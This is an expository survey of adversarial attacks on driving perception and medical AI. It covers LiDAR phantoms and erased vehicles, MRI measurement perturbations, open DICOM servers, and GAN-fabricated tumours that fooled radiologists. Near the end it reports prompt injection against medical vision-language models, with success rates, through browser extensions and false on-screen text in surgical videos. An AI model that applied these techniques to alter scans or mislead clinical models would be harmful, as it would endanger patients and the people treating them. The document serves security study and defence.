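Several other findings suggest that published success rates are optimistic. Attackers rarely know a car's exact sensors, software and position, yet one satellite-navigation attack relied on the victim's own LiDAR data. In another study, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one. Real driving software also contains ordinary safeguards that experiments leave out. For example, researchers attacked a neural predictor that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo doesn't predict the movement of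 parked cars, so an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out would fail.

Some small errors can still cause larger ones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed this in three cases using recorded driving data. When they changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the system stopped predicting its movement. Delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a detector that used both LiDAR and cameras miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it. None of these errors requires detailed control over an image, but the researchers inserted them in software rather than attacking real sensors.

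Control systems can tolerate some errors too. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues note that flight controllers don't respond to most oscillations faster than about 5 cycles a second, including those that sound induces in a gyroscope. A steady error is more dangerous because it accumulates. A gyroscope measures how fast the heading changes, so if it is wrong by 1 degree a second and nothing corrects it, the estimated heading is wrong by 60 degrees after a minute.

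People draw the graph by hand as a tool for reasoning. In a small study, 15 specialists each checked a graph of an attack they had published or knew well. At least 90% judged it correct or largely correct on every aspect of accuracy, but only 53% were satisfied with its treatment of uncertainty. The survey also excludes cars in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions. These cars have no separate tracker or predictor, so these routes may not apply to them.

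### Would a better detector or a second sensor help?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested nine LiDAR detectors by altering recordings of 195 real drives. In some versions they added a phantom vehicle, built from the LiDAR echoes of a real one. In others they removed most or all of the points in a sector around a real vehicle. Each attack lasted about three seconds.

| Detector | Score on ordinary data | Phantom accepted | Vehicle hidden, 90% of points removed | Vehicle hidden, all points removed |
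|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 77% | 100% |
| LoGoNet (camera and LiDAR) | 68.6 | 37% | 68% | 100% |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 37% | 71% | 100% |
| MSF (8 frames) | 74.4 | 54% | 54% | 99% |
| PTT (32 frames) | 74.9 | 50% | 50% | 99% |

The figures for phantoms apply to a stationary vehicle made of 500 to 1,000 points. Detectors that did better on ordinary data were generally better at finding a vehicle from its few remaining points, but they also accepted more phantoms. When the attacker removed every point, hardly any detector found the vehicle.

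This pattern fits the earlier argument that a more accurate model can help an attacker who replaces the data. Zhang, Panse and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Developers often train these detectors by pasting recorded vehicles into other scenes, much as the attacker does. As a partial test, they gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene had been occupied. It resisted removal better but accepted more phantoms in five of six settings.

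Detectors that use several frames rely mainly on the latest one. With one four-frame detector, removing points from the current frame alone hid the target about 47% of the time. The rate reached about 90% once all four frames were affected, then fell to about 15% as soon as a clean frame arrived. To keep a vehicle hidden, the attacker has to keep removing points without interruption. The attacks were simulated, so results might differ on actual hardware.

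The camera in LoGoNet gave little protection, even though the attack did not alter its images. LoGoNet was slightly better than the four single-frame LiDAR detectors at finding partly erased vehicles, but no better at rejecting phantoms.

One false sensor can dominate a combined estimate. Suppose a car measures the distance to an obstacle with a LiDAR, which has a typical error of 0.1 metres, and a camera, which has a typical error of 1 metre. The standard way to combine the readings weights each by one over the square of its error, so the LiDAR counts 100 times as much as the camera. If an attacker moves the LiDAR reading by 10 metres, the combined estimate moves by 9.9 metres. The system can avoid this if it detects that the readings disagree, but it then has to determine which one is wrong. The half-of-sensors limit means that comparing only two sensors can't settle that.

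Hallyburton and Pajic tested this on a real tactical autonomous vehicle that ran its normal driving software and had working cameras. In one demonstration, the hidden program stopped the LiDAR's output and the vehicle made an emergency stop. In another, false people appeared across its path until it gave up its mission. In the third, the program erased a traffic barrel from the LiDAR data and the vehicle drove into it. The researchers ran each demonstration once, under supervision, and didn't examine how the software combined its sensors, so the tests don't show why the cameras failed to prevent the collision. The collision does show that a vehicle with working cameras can hit an obstacle that is missing from its LiDAR data.

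A more careful attacker can avoid a disagreement between the sensors. A camera gives the direction of an object much more reliably than its distance. If the camera sees a real car, any LiDAR points along the same line of sight will roughly agree with the picture. In earlier work, Hallyburton and colleagues used this to make false LiDAR objects consistent with an untouched camera. Other researchers have designed physical objects that both sensors miss.

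The attacker can also inject signals into both sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies in *The Next Frontier in AV Security* and found that only a few had tested attacks on combined sensors. In an entirely digital demonstration, they combined an infrared attack on the camera with false LiDAR points so that both sensors detected the same phantom object. On a real road, the attacker would have to match the position and timing of the two signals while the car moved.

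The protection a second sensor adds depends on what it shares with the first. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues point out that different types of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not affect the other. But interference through a shared power supply can reach all the sensors at once.

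## Who could alter a medical scan or reading, and at what point?

In a hospital, an attacker doesn't have to aim light or sound at a sensor, because a scan passes through many people's hands and several computers on its way to a diagnosis. In the 2025 version of their survey, Chang and colleagues describe five kinds of attacker:

- Patients usually can't reach the hospital's AI systems, but they supply some of the data themselves, especially in telemedicine.
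- Clinicians can submit data to a model and see its answers, usually without knowing how it works inside. A dishonest one might want to bill for unnecessary treatment.
- AI providers run the model, often in the cloud. Researchers usually assume that a provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may pry into patients' data but won't tamper with the model.
- Insurers and other outside organisations may have the most money at stake. They have little access, so they would probably need an accomplice.
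- Criminals have no legitimate access. They get in through known flaws in PACS software and old operating systems, or by tricking staff.

The list omits a hospital's IT staff and the engineers who maintain its scanners, although they may have more access than anyone on it.

The table shows where these people could alter a CT or MRI scan, which a computer has to reconstruct from raw measurements before anyone can view it.

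| Stage | Who could act there | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The patient, or the clinician operating the machine | Wholesale replacement, by scanning somebody else |
| Raw measurements | Maintenance engineers, or a criminal who has broken into the scanner | A small perturbation, which can become a fabricated finding in the finished image; wholesale replacement |
| Reconstruction | The same people, and the supplier of the software | All three kinds of change |
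| PACS and its network | IT staff, clinicians with enough access, or a criminal | All three, possibly for every patient |
| Cloud AI service | The AI provider, a criminal, or a clinician who uploads scans | All three, but often only in the model's copy |
| Viewing station | The radiologist, or a criminal who has infected the computer | All three, but perhaps only in the radiologist's copy |

Replacing a scan at the machine takes no technical skill. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual safeguard, in which a technician checks the patient's identity against details that an assistant has entered in the schedule. This prevents accidental mix-ups, but it wouldn't stop a technician who was part of the fraud. Patients sometimes bring scans from elsewhere on a DVD, and they could make any of the three kinds of change before the hospital receives the file.

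### Tampering before there is an image

An MRI scanner doesn't record a picture directly. It measures spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly coarse and fine patterns of stripes are present in a slice of the body. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, write the process as

y = Φx + e

where x is the true image, y is the list of measurements, e is noise and Φ is a table of numbers that describes how the scanner measures. The power grid had more meters than unknowns, but an MRI scanner normally takes fewer measurements than the image has unknowns, because a full scan would take hours instead of minutes. Many different images therefore fit the same measurements, and the reconstruction software has to choose among them. Older software chooses by fixed mathematical rules. Newer software uses neural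 networks trained on earlier scans, which produce cleaner pictures but sometimes add details that aren't there or remove ones that are.

Buğday and colleagues looked for small changes to the measurements that would make a network add a short white line to the middle of the reconstructed image. Their method, much like projected gradient descent, used 150 steps to push the chosen region towards a target picture containing the line, while keeping the rest close to the original reconstruction. They tested two networks on knee and brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection.

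Pictures made from the original and altered measurements without a neural network were practically identical, with an average similarity score of 1.00 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When neural networks processed the same measurements, the average similarity fell to between 0.68 and 0.98, depending on the network and the type of scan. The distortion often spread well beyond the line. In some knee scans the shape of the joint changed, and some brain scans showed folds that didn't exist.

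In this attack, the attacker slightly perturbs the measurements, and the hospital's own software turns that perturbation into a false detail in the image. The attack therefore starts in one column of the earlier table and ends in another. The radiologist and any diagnostic model then receive the same false image. Comparing the network's image with one made by older software did not expose the tampering. Scores for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely on three standard measures of image quality.

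The attacker needs the network's gradients and write access to the raw measurements. A white line also does not look much like a tumour, and no radiologists assessed the results. An earlier study, *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022), gives a more clinical example. A knee scan showed a mild ligament sprain. After researchers added a little computed noise to the measurements, one network's image suggested an acute injury and another's suggested an old tear.

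Tampering with raw measurements can also mislead a diagnostic model while the picture still looks normal. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, added a fixed pattern to raw CT measurements and reconstructed the images with a standard method that uses no neural network. The images had a similarity score of 0.979, but a COVID-19 classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer 98.4% of the time. At a tenth of the strength, the pattern worked only 2.7% of the time. The classifier responded to the pattern because the researchers had trained it on tampered scans. A real attacker would therefore have to corrupt the model's training and also gain access to the scanner or the link that carries its measurements.

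An attacker could plausibly break into a scanner. Mirsky and colleagues note that in 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed that one line of Philips CT scanners had flaws that took little skill to exploit, and that scanners rarely receive software updates.

### Why a DICOM file may prove little

After reconstruction, the image travels to the PACS as a DICOM file. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) explains how little the DICOM standard requires a server to check. A connecting computer sends its own name and the name of the system it is contacting. The server may reject unknown names, but the names travel unencrypted and anyone can copy them. The message can also include a password or other credentials, but the standard makes these optional and allows the server to ignore them.

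The DICOM standard doesn't require a server to give different users different rights. A computer that has connected can often search the patient records, copy files and store new ones. Someone who can store files can add an invented scan, and someone who can also copy and delete them can swap a genuine scan for an edited version. DICOM supports encrypted connections, but few systems use them, so someone who controls the network between two machines may be able to alter a scan in transit.

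Yaben and colleagues installed six products from five vendors and tested them with their default settings. None required users to authenticate, and none encrypted its connections. Only one checked the names and network addresses of connecting computers. The researchers had turned off the Windows firewall for these tests, which a careful hospital would not do.

Stronger protections exist, such as digital signatures, which *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) includes among its building blocks. But a signature helps only if the sender adds it and the recipient checks it. The problem may be worse where nobody audits the system. *Medico-legal considerations in post-mortem imaging data* describes UK services that don't undergo routine cybersecurity audits, even though their scans may become legal evidence.

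### DICOM services on the open internet

In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues searched the internet for DICOM services and found 6,646 addresses that seemed to offer one. They judged 2,625 of these to be false positives, such as decoys that security researchers had set up to observe attackers. Of the remaining 4,021, 42 refused a connection and 3,979 accepted one without encryption or credentials. Of those that accepted, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

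To avoid touching patients' data, the researchers stopped after a harmless command that checks whether the server responds, so they did not test whether anyone could alter an image. The 3,979 systems they counted let a stranger connect, but some may block more dangerous commands. The tests on newly installed software suggest that many would not. Yaben and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 3,806 servers exposed more than 16 million personal records without authentication, though that shows only that outsiders could read data.

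It is also unclear how many of these systems belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, because public records of who owns an address are incomplete. Their search also missed some exposed systems, because it covered only five common network ports and left out web portals. About half the services had become unreachable by April, which the researchers attribute mostly to temporary installations and changing addresses. They then notified those responsible, but by May fewer than 5% of the changes they observed were meaningful improvements in security.

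They also ran two decoy servers for 324 days, one on their university's network and one with a cloud provider in Frankfurt. Visitors from 131 addresses sent 212 commands to check that the servers were responding. Only three sources requested patient records. Their 15 searches were for all patients, and each returned all 50 invented records. Twelve of the searches came from an academic institution that says on its website that it carries out only non-malicious scans.

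Yaben and colleagues report no attempts to add or alter scans, but their decoy servers were unlikely to reveal any. The software imitated only some DICOM commands, such as searching and retrieving. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had also identified both servers as decoys, so a skilled attacker could have known to avoid them.

### Inside the hospital's network

A PACS that is not directly on the internet may still be reachable through other computers. In the typical network that Mirsky and colleagues describe, the department's administrative assistant's computer connects to both the PACS and the internet. Doctors in other departments open scans from their own workstations, and some radiologists work from home. A partner clinic may have a link too. An attacker who takes over one of these computers can try to reach the PACS from it.

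The number of scans an attacker can alter depends on which system they reach. The PACS server holds every scan. An attacker who has the right password or finds a flaw can get into it through the radiology information system, which manages orders and reports. A radiologist's own computer gives access only to the scans the radiologist opens there.

Mirsky and colleagues tested one hospital's defences with its permission. They entered the radiology department at night and connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network, which took 30 seconds. They could then control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. To avoid involving patients, they scanned a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images twice, once without encryption to an internal viewing service and once to the PACS over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. The researchers could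 read both. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The test covered a single hospital and is now at least seven years old, but the reasons the researchers found for the lack of encryption are probably common. Older scanners and databases often don't support it, and some hospitals wrongly assume that a PACS without a direct internet connection doesn't need it.

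A radiologist may read a scan soon after the machine takes it, which leaves little time to edit it by hand. Mirsky and colleagues therefore wrote software that can add or remove signs of lung cancer automatically, and it deceived all three radiologists they tested. Someone could install such software once and set it to act when a particular patient is scanned. A criminal might also alter a few scans at random and demand payment for revealing which ones. Mirsky and colleagues expect that someone committing insurance fraud would find a small clinic much easier to attack than a hospital.

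### Cloud services and viewing stations

An AI provider that wanted a false result would have little reason to edit the scan, because it could change the model or send back a different answer. Tampering with the scan makes more sense for an outsider who can reach the data on its way to the provider but can't reach the model.

Clinicians can change the input more easily, since they often choose which image to upload. In the insurance cases that Finlayson and colleagues described, the clinician can edit the image before the insurer's model receives it. Insurers have little access to a hospital's systems, as Chang and colleagues point out, but an insurer that runs its own model to approve claims controls everything that happens after the scan arrives.

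An attacker who has infected a radiologist's viewing station can change the picture on the screen while the PACS keeps the genuine file. If a diagnostic model has already read the file from the PACS, its answer may contradict what the radiologist sees. The radiologist might reasonably assume the model was wrong, and would discover the tampering only if somebody opened the scan on another computer.

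### Glucose meters and heart monitors

Researchers have studied images far more than other medical data. Of the healthcare AI security studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 41.1% were about diagnosis from images and only 2% were about predicting disease risk.

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues examined 20 AI-based devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and looked for weaknesses in the equipment that supplies their data. They list a flaw in some portable heart monitors that an attacker could exploit only from nearby. They found no known flaw in a retinal camera itself, but it came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws. The maker of the diagnostic software had assessed the security of its own program but not that of the camera. For 11 of the 20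 devices, the researchers found no security guideline that the manufacturer had followed.

They also tested an attack on insulin advice. Some diabetes apps predict a patient's glucose level from recent glucose readings, meals and insulin doses, then recommend a dose. The researchers assumed that an attacker could exploit known Bluetooth flaws to change the readings on their way from the sensor to the phone. The attacker could also read the other data on the phone, which would help in choosing believable false readings. The maker of the commercial app they had in mind doesn't disclose its model, so they used a published model with data from six patients.

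The attack replaced low or normal glucose readings with high ones, of at least 125 milligrams per decilitre for a fasting patient or 180 after a meal. In some tests, the model then predicted high glucose every time, which in a real patient could lead to a dangerous overdose of insulin. The false readings did not have to stay close to the true ones, so the attack is closer to replacing the data than to making a small change, and a more accurate model might not prevent it. The researchers changed numbers in a dataset and did not attack a working app.

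On 30 January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* described a hidden function that connected to a fixed internet address and was present in all three software versions its analysts examined. The monitor could also send patients' data outside the hospital. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA warned that an intruder could take control of the device and corrupt its data. The FDA advised staff to disconnect the monitors from the network and to watch for vital signs that didn't match the patient's condition. Neither agency knew of any attacks.

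The security company Claroty took one of the monitors apart and disputed the word "backdoor". Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that the cause was most likely poor design. Contec's manuals list the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central server. But the same address exists on the public internet, so a monitor might contact an outside computer if the hospital had set up its network differently. Claroty still considered the flaw serious. In 2022, its researchers had used it to take over a monitor and display false vital signs, which would mislead a nurse at the bedside as well as any model that used the readings.

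CISA's February 2025 revision, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, still refers to hidden functionality and adds a related flaw that Claroty had reported. In July 2025, the FDA announced a software patch from Contec that removes the monitor's networking functions, so staff can read vital signs only at the bedside.

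## Which misleads a diagnosis more, a small perturbation or a fabricated finding?

An attacker who can rewrite a stored scan can add faint noise to it or draw a tumour in it. In some experiments, small perturbations misled diagnostic models every time, but they leave the patient's real condition visible to any doctor who looks at the scan. Fabricated findings have misled both models and doctors. The main experiments did not test both attacks on the same scans and readers, so any comparison has to allow for differences between the experiments.

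### Attacks that mislead only the model

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on the leading medical systems of the time. One looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For each, the researchers took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on medical images.

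The attacks on each classifier used 20 steps of projected gradient descent and changed each pixel by at most 0.02, or about 5 grey levels. The black-box tests used transfer attacks computed on a separately trained network of the same design. The tests also included adversarial patches. The table gives the share of images that each classifier still got right.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
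|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

In the white-box test with small perturbations, the classifiers misclassified every image, with an average confidence of 100%. The black-box results are probably better than most attackers could achieve, since the attacker in that test already knew the network's design. Finlayson and colleagues considered assuming this knowledge fair for medicine, where most successful published classifiers adapted one of a few standard networks.

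For the control in the last row, the researchers took images that the model very confidently assigned to the attacker's chosen answer, shrank them, and pasted them onto other images at random angles. These patches did much less damage than computed ones, but the accuracy figures understate their effect on chest X-rays. A second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. It fell from 0.937 to 0.539, little better than guessing. Accuracy probably stayed high because most test images showed healthy lungs.

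Finlayson and colleagues judged the faint noise invisible, but they had no doctors read the images. The noise would probably have misled few doctors, since the clinicians in Pal and colleagues' study rarely changed their single-disease readings after an attack.

Small perturbations can still mislead medical models. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that perturbations with almost the same limit, 0.021, caused misdiagnoses of chest X-rays. But such attacks can be fragile. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports that adding a little random noise to an attacked scan usually moves the model's answer back towards the correct one.

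### A tumour that misleads the radiologist too

Mirsky and colleagues' tampering software, CT-GAN, adds or erases lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancerous. It uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), each a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces fake images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

The researchers cut small blocks out of real CT scans, blanked out the middle of each, and trained two generators to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One trained only on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it fills any gap with a large nodule. The other trained on harmless specks less than 3 millimetres across, so it replaces a tumour with almost normal tissue. The software then blends the block back into the scan and adds grain to hide the blurring.

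The gap contains 4,096 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, while a full scan can have more than 157 million. A fabricated nodule therefore alters only a tiny share of the values, but the change is large under the maximum norm because solid tissue replaces air.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience each read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. The software had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from 30, and the other 20 were genuine. Mirsky and colleagues report that the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and missed it in 94% of those whose nodules had been removed. In the patient-by-patient results, the figure for removals is slightly lower, at 81 of 90 readings (90%). The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans, so poor reading does not explain their errors on the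 altered ones.

The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. An attacker might therefore frighten a patient or disrupt their career even if later tests found no cancer.

The researchers also tested the lung-screening model that won a million-dollar competition in 2017. They state that it misdiagnosed every tampered patient, but their detailed results show errors on all 30 additions and 26 of the 30 removals. CT-GAN used no information about the model.

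In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack and looked for it in 20 new scans. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed, although another part of the paper gives 70% and 90%. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only 15 readings of five scans. Knowing about the attack helped less with removals, perhaps because an erased tumour leaves nothing suspicious to examine. This knowledge also made the radiologists doubt genuine scans, and they had little confidence in their decisions.

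Mirsky and colleagues also tried pasting real tumours into healthy scans. One radiologist, asked to separate ten such scans from ten genuine ones, identified all ten fakes but also called three genuine scans fake. The researchers contrast this result with CT-GAN's nearly perfect success against radiologists who suspected nothing. Radiologists who had been warned are a fairer comparison, and most of the cancers CT-GAN added deceived them too.

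Later researchers have used newer image generators for the same purpose. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes M3DSynth, a collection of 8,577 lung CT images in which Zingarini and colleagues added or removed nodules. These changes could also mislead automated diagnosis.

### Adding disease to X-rays and mammograms

CT-GAN works on a finding in one place, but some diseases affect much of an image. In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) therefore redrew the whole image while trying to keep it recognisable as the same patient, so that it would pass an identity check.

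Jekyll uses one generator to turn a healthy image into a diseased one and another to turn it back. Training penalises the pair if the round trip does not return the original image, which makes the first generator less likely to discard the patient's anatomy. Two classifiers add penalties, one if the disease is missing and one if the patient's identifying features have changed. Without them, the method added a convincing enlarged heart in 45.2% of cases, compared with 82.8% for the full version.

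| Disease added | Classifier found the disease | Classifier matched the right patient |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-ray) | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Advanced diabetic eye disease (retina) | 100% | 88.4% |

These figures come from classifiers that were separate from the ones used to train Jekyll and were trained on data from different patients. However, the two for detecting disease in X-rays were only about 80% accurate on genuine images.

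Mangaokar and colleagues also asked three resident physicians to look for an enlarged heart in 150 X-rays. At least two of the three saw an enlarged heart in 80% of the fakes and in 88% of the genuine X-rays of patients with the condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but 50 images per group may have been too few to detect a real difference. The physicians then tried to tell 50 fakes from 50 genuine X-rays and were right 50.3% of the time on average, no better than chance.

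All three had experience with chest X-rays, but none was a radiologist. Jekyll's images were only 256 pixels square, far coarser than a hospital X-ray, so small flaws would have been harder to see. The researchers used only fakes that a classifier had already given a high probability of showing the disease.

Jekyll can also imitate a worsening disease. It blends the healthy and diseased versions of an X-ray in different proportions, so the heart appears to grow from one visit to the next. A doctor who reviewed several examples found them plausible. If the attacker had also altered the earlier X-rays, comparing a new one with them could reinforce a false diagnosis.

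In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh trained GANs to add signs of breast cancer to mammograms or remove them. The altered versions misled their diagnostic model on 69.1% of the images it had first classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer misled it on 42 of 44 images, and adding them misled it on 209 of 319.

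The model was fairly weak. It had missed 30 of the 74 genuine cancer images before any attack, and the 69.1% figure excludes those images. It also separated the fakes by their false labels (AUROC 0.94) better than it separated the genuine images by their true labels (AUROC 0.82). The generators may have produced clearer signs of cancer, or of its absence, than real patients usually show.

Adding cancer was harder than removing it in the Pittsburgh study, but in the CT-GAN study the lung-screening model was fooled by every addition and by all but a few removals. The two studies therefore don't show that either adding or removing cancer is generally easier.

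### Spotting a fake is a different task from diagnosis

Zhou and colleagues also asked five breast-imaging specialists to judge only whether each image was real or fake, not to diagnose it. In a mixed set of 436 images, they identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The researchers then showed them 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed alongside, and tested them on a new set.

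| Reader's experience | Fakes identified before training | Fakes identified after training | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the share of fakes that readers identified rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images they recognised fell from 83% to 78%. The second reader caught more fakes mainly by becoming more suspicious, and ended up rejecting about half the genuine mammograms.

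*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a larger study published in March 2026. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. One set contained ChatGPT-generated images of various body parts, and the other contained chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised image generator developed at Stanford.

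The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set included fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, although bone and joint specialists did better than other radiologists.

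GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all since replaced by newer models, scored between 57% and 85% on the same test. Even GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, missed some. On the RoentGen images, the radiologists scored 62% to 78% and the models 52% to 89%.

The study tested whether people and models can recognise a fake, not whether a fake changes a diagnosis. An X-ray invented by ChatGPT doesn't come from a real patient, so there is no correct diagnosis to miss. It could support a fraudulent injury claim, which is one of Tordjman's main concerns. To mislead a hospital about a real patient, an attacker would also have to make the image match that patient's body and medical history.

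A doctor can also accept a fake as genuine without making the diagnosis the attacker wants. In the Jekyll study, most of the physicians saw no enlarged heart in about a fifth of the fakes. Even a doctor who recognises a fake may not know what the genuine image showed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, came closer to the problem of altering an existing patient's X-ray. They used two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, to produce X-rays of four lung and heart conditions. They gave the generator either a written description alone or a written description and a normal X-ray from a person of similar age and the same sex.

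Four radiologists identified 56.1% of the fake X-rays made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray. They also wrongly called 7.6% of genuine X-rays fake. If a set of 1,000 X-rays contained one fake made from a real X-ray, readers with these error rates would reject about 76 genuine images and usually miss the fake.

The radiologists received a description of the disease with every image, so the study did not test their diagnoses either. It does show that an attacker no longer needs to train a special network, as Mirsky and colleagues had to. The starting image also matters in practice, because someone who tampers with a hospital's files will usually have the patient's own X-ray.

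### Attacks on models that answer in words

Commercial vision-language models are a more realistic black-box test than a copy of ResNet-50, because attackers rarely have the models' parameters. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six such models with small perturbations calculated on four publicly available image networks.

The method changes only patches of background, by up to 16 grey levels, and leaves the region that matters for diagnosis unchanged. It adjusts those patches until the public networks' internal representations of them resemble those of a picture containing the text of a false diagnosis. It also tries to shift the model's attention from the diseased area to the background.

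An AI judge scored the answers, giving high marks to plausible but wrong diagnoses. The average scores were 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen, two openly available models, but about 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are more resistant. Another possible explanation is that these models have less in common with the networks the researchers used to calculate the attack.

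The score also depended on the size of the change. With a limit of 4 grey levels, close to the limit in the 2018 experiments, the score was 0.43 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A perturbation computed on substitutes may therefore have to be larger, and so easier to see, than one computed on the model itself.

These scores do not measure the share of patients misdiagnosed. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, the attack made one medical model misclassify the image more than 90% of the time. Three medical interns rated how well the altered images preserved the originals' quality, giving the new attack an average of 3.5 and two earlier attacks 3.1 and 1.5. The ratings suggest that the new attack's changes were less noticeable than those of the earlier attacks, but they do not show that a radiologist would miss them.

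*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes one case in which a small perturbation changed GPT-4.1's reading of a chest X-ray from lung opacity to COVID-19. Both readings expressed high confidence.

Prompt injection doesn't require this calculation. Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension could add the attacker's text to a doctor's request before it reaches the model. Across the four models they tested, prompt injection succeeded in 32% of cases for ultrasound and endoscopy images, 49% for MRI, 58% for CT and 61% for microscope images of tissue.

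Zhang and colleagues tested false text on 100 surgical video clips covering eight kinds of decision, including whether a polyp was present and whether a needle remained in the patient. When the text stayed on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 65% to 24%. When the text appeared only briefly near the start or end, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 71% to 73%.

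The false text could make models report findings that weren't there as well as miss real ones. On clips without bleeding, falsely stating that there was bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. The researchers also asked the models to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text caused errors in those descriptions too, so a surgeon who checked the model's reasoning might find a consistent but false account, although a surgeon watching the video would still see whether the patient was bleeding.

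### Comparing the experiments

If a model makes the diagnosis alone, either kind of attack can work, and the better choice depends on what the attacker knows. A small perturbation is most reliable when the attacker has the model's parameters. When the attacker had only a substitute model, perturbations almost always succeeded on retinal photographs but succeeded much less often against some commercial and reasoning models. CT-GAN misled a screening model on 56 of 60 scans without any knowledge of the model, because it changed the evidence in the scans. A fabricated finding may therefore be more dependable, even against a model, for an attacker who can edit scans but can't study the model.

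If a radiologist also reads the altered scan, there is clearer evidence that a fabricated finding misleads the diagnosis more than a small perturbation does. The CT-GAN and Jekyll studies both measured diagnoses, and in both the readers usually accepted the false evidence. A small perturbation can succeed only if the radiologist trusts the model's answer over the scan. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues tested how often radiologists do that.

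| Study | Access assumed | Size of change | Who was fooled | What the design cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Write access to the image, plus the model or a copy of the same design | Up to 0.02 per value, or a visible patch | Three classifiers | Whether a doctor would accept the wrong answer |
| Mirsky and colleagues | Write access to the scan; no knowledge of the model | One to four nodules added, or all nodules removed | Three radiologists and a screening model | How radiologists would do if tampering were rare |
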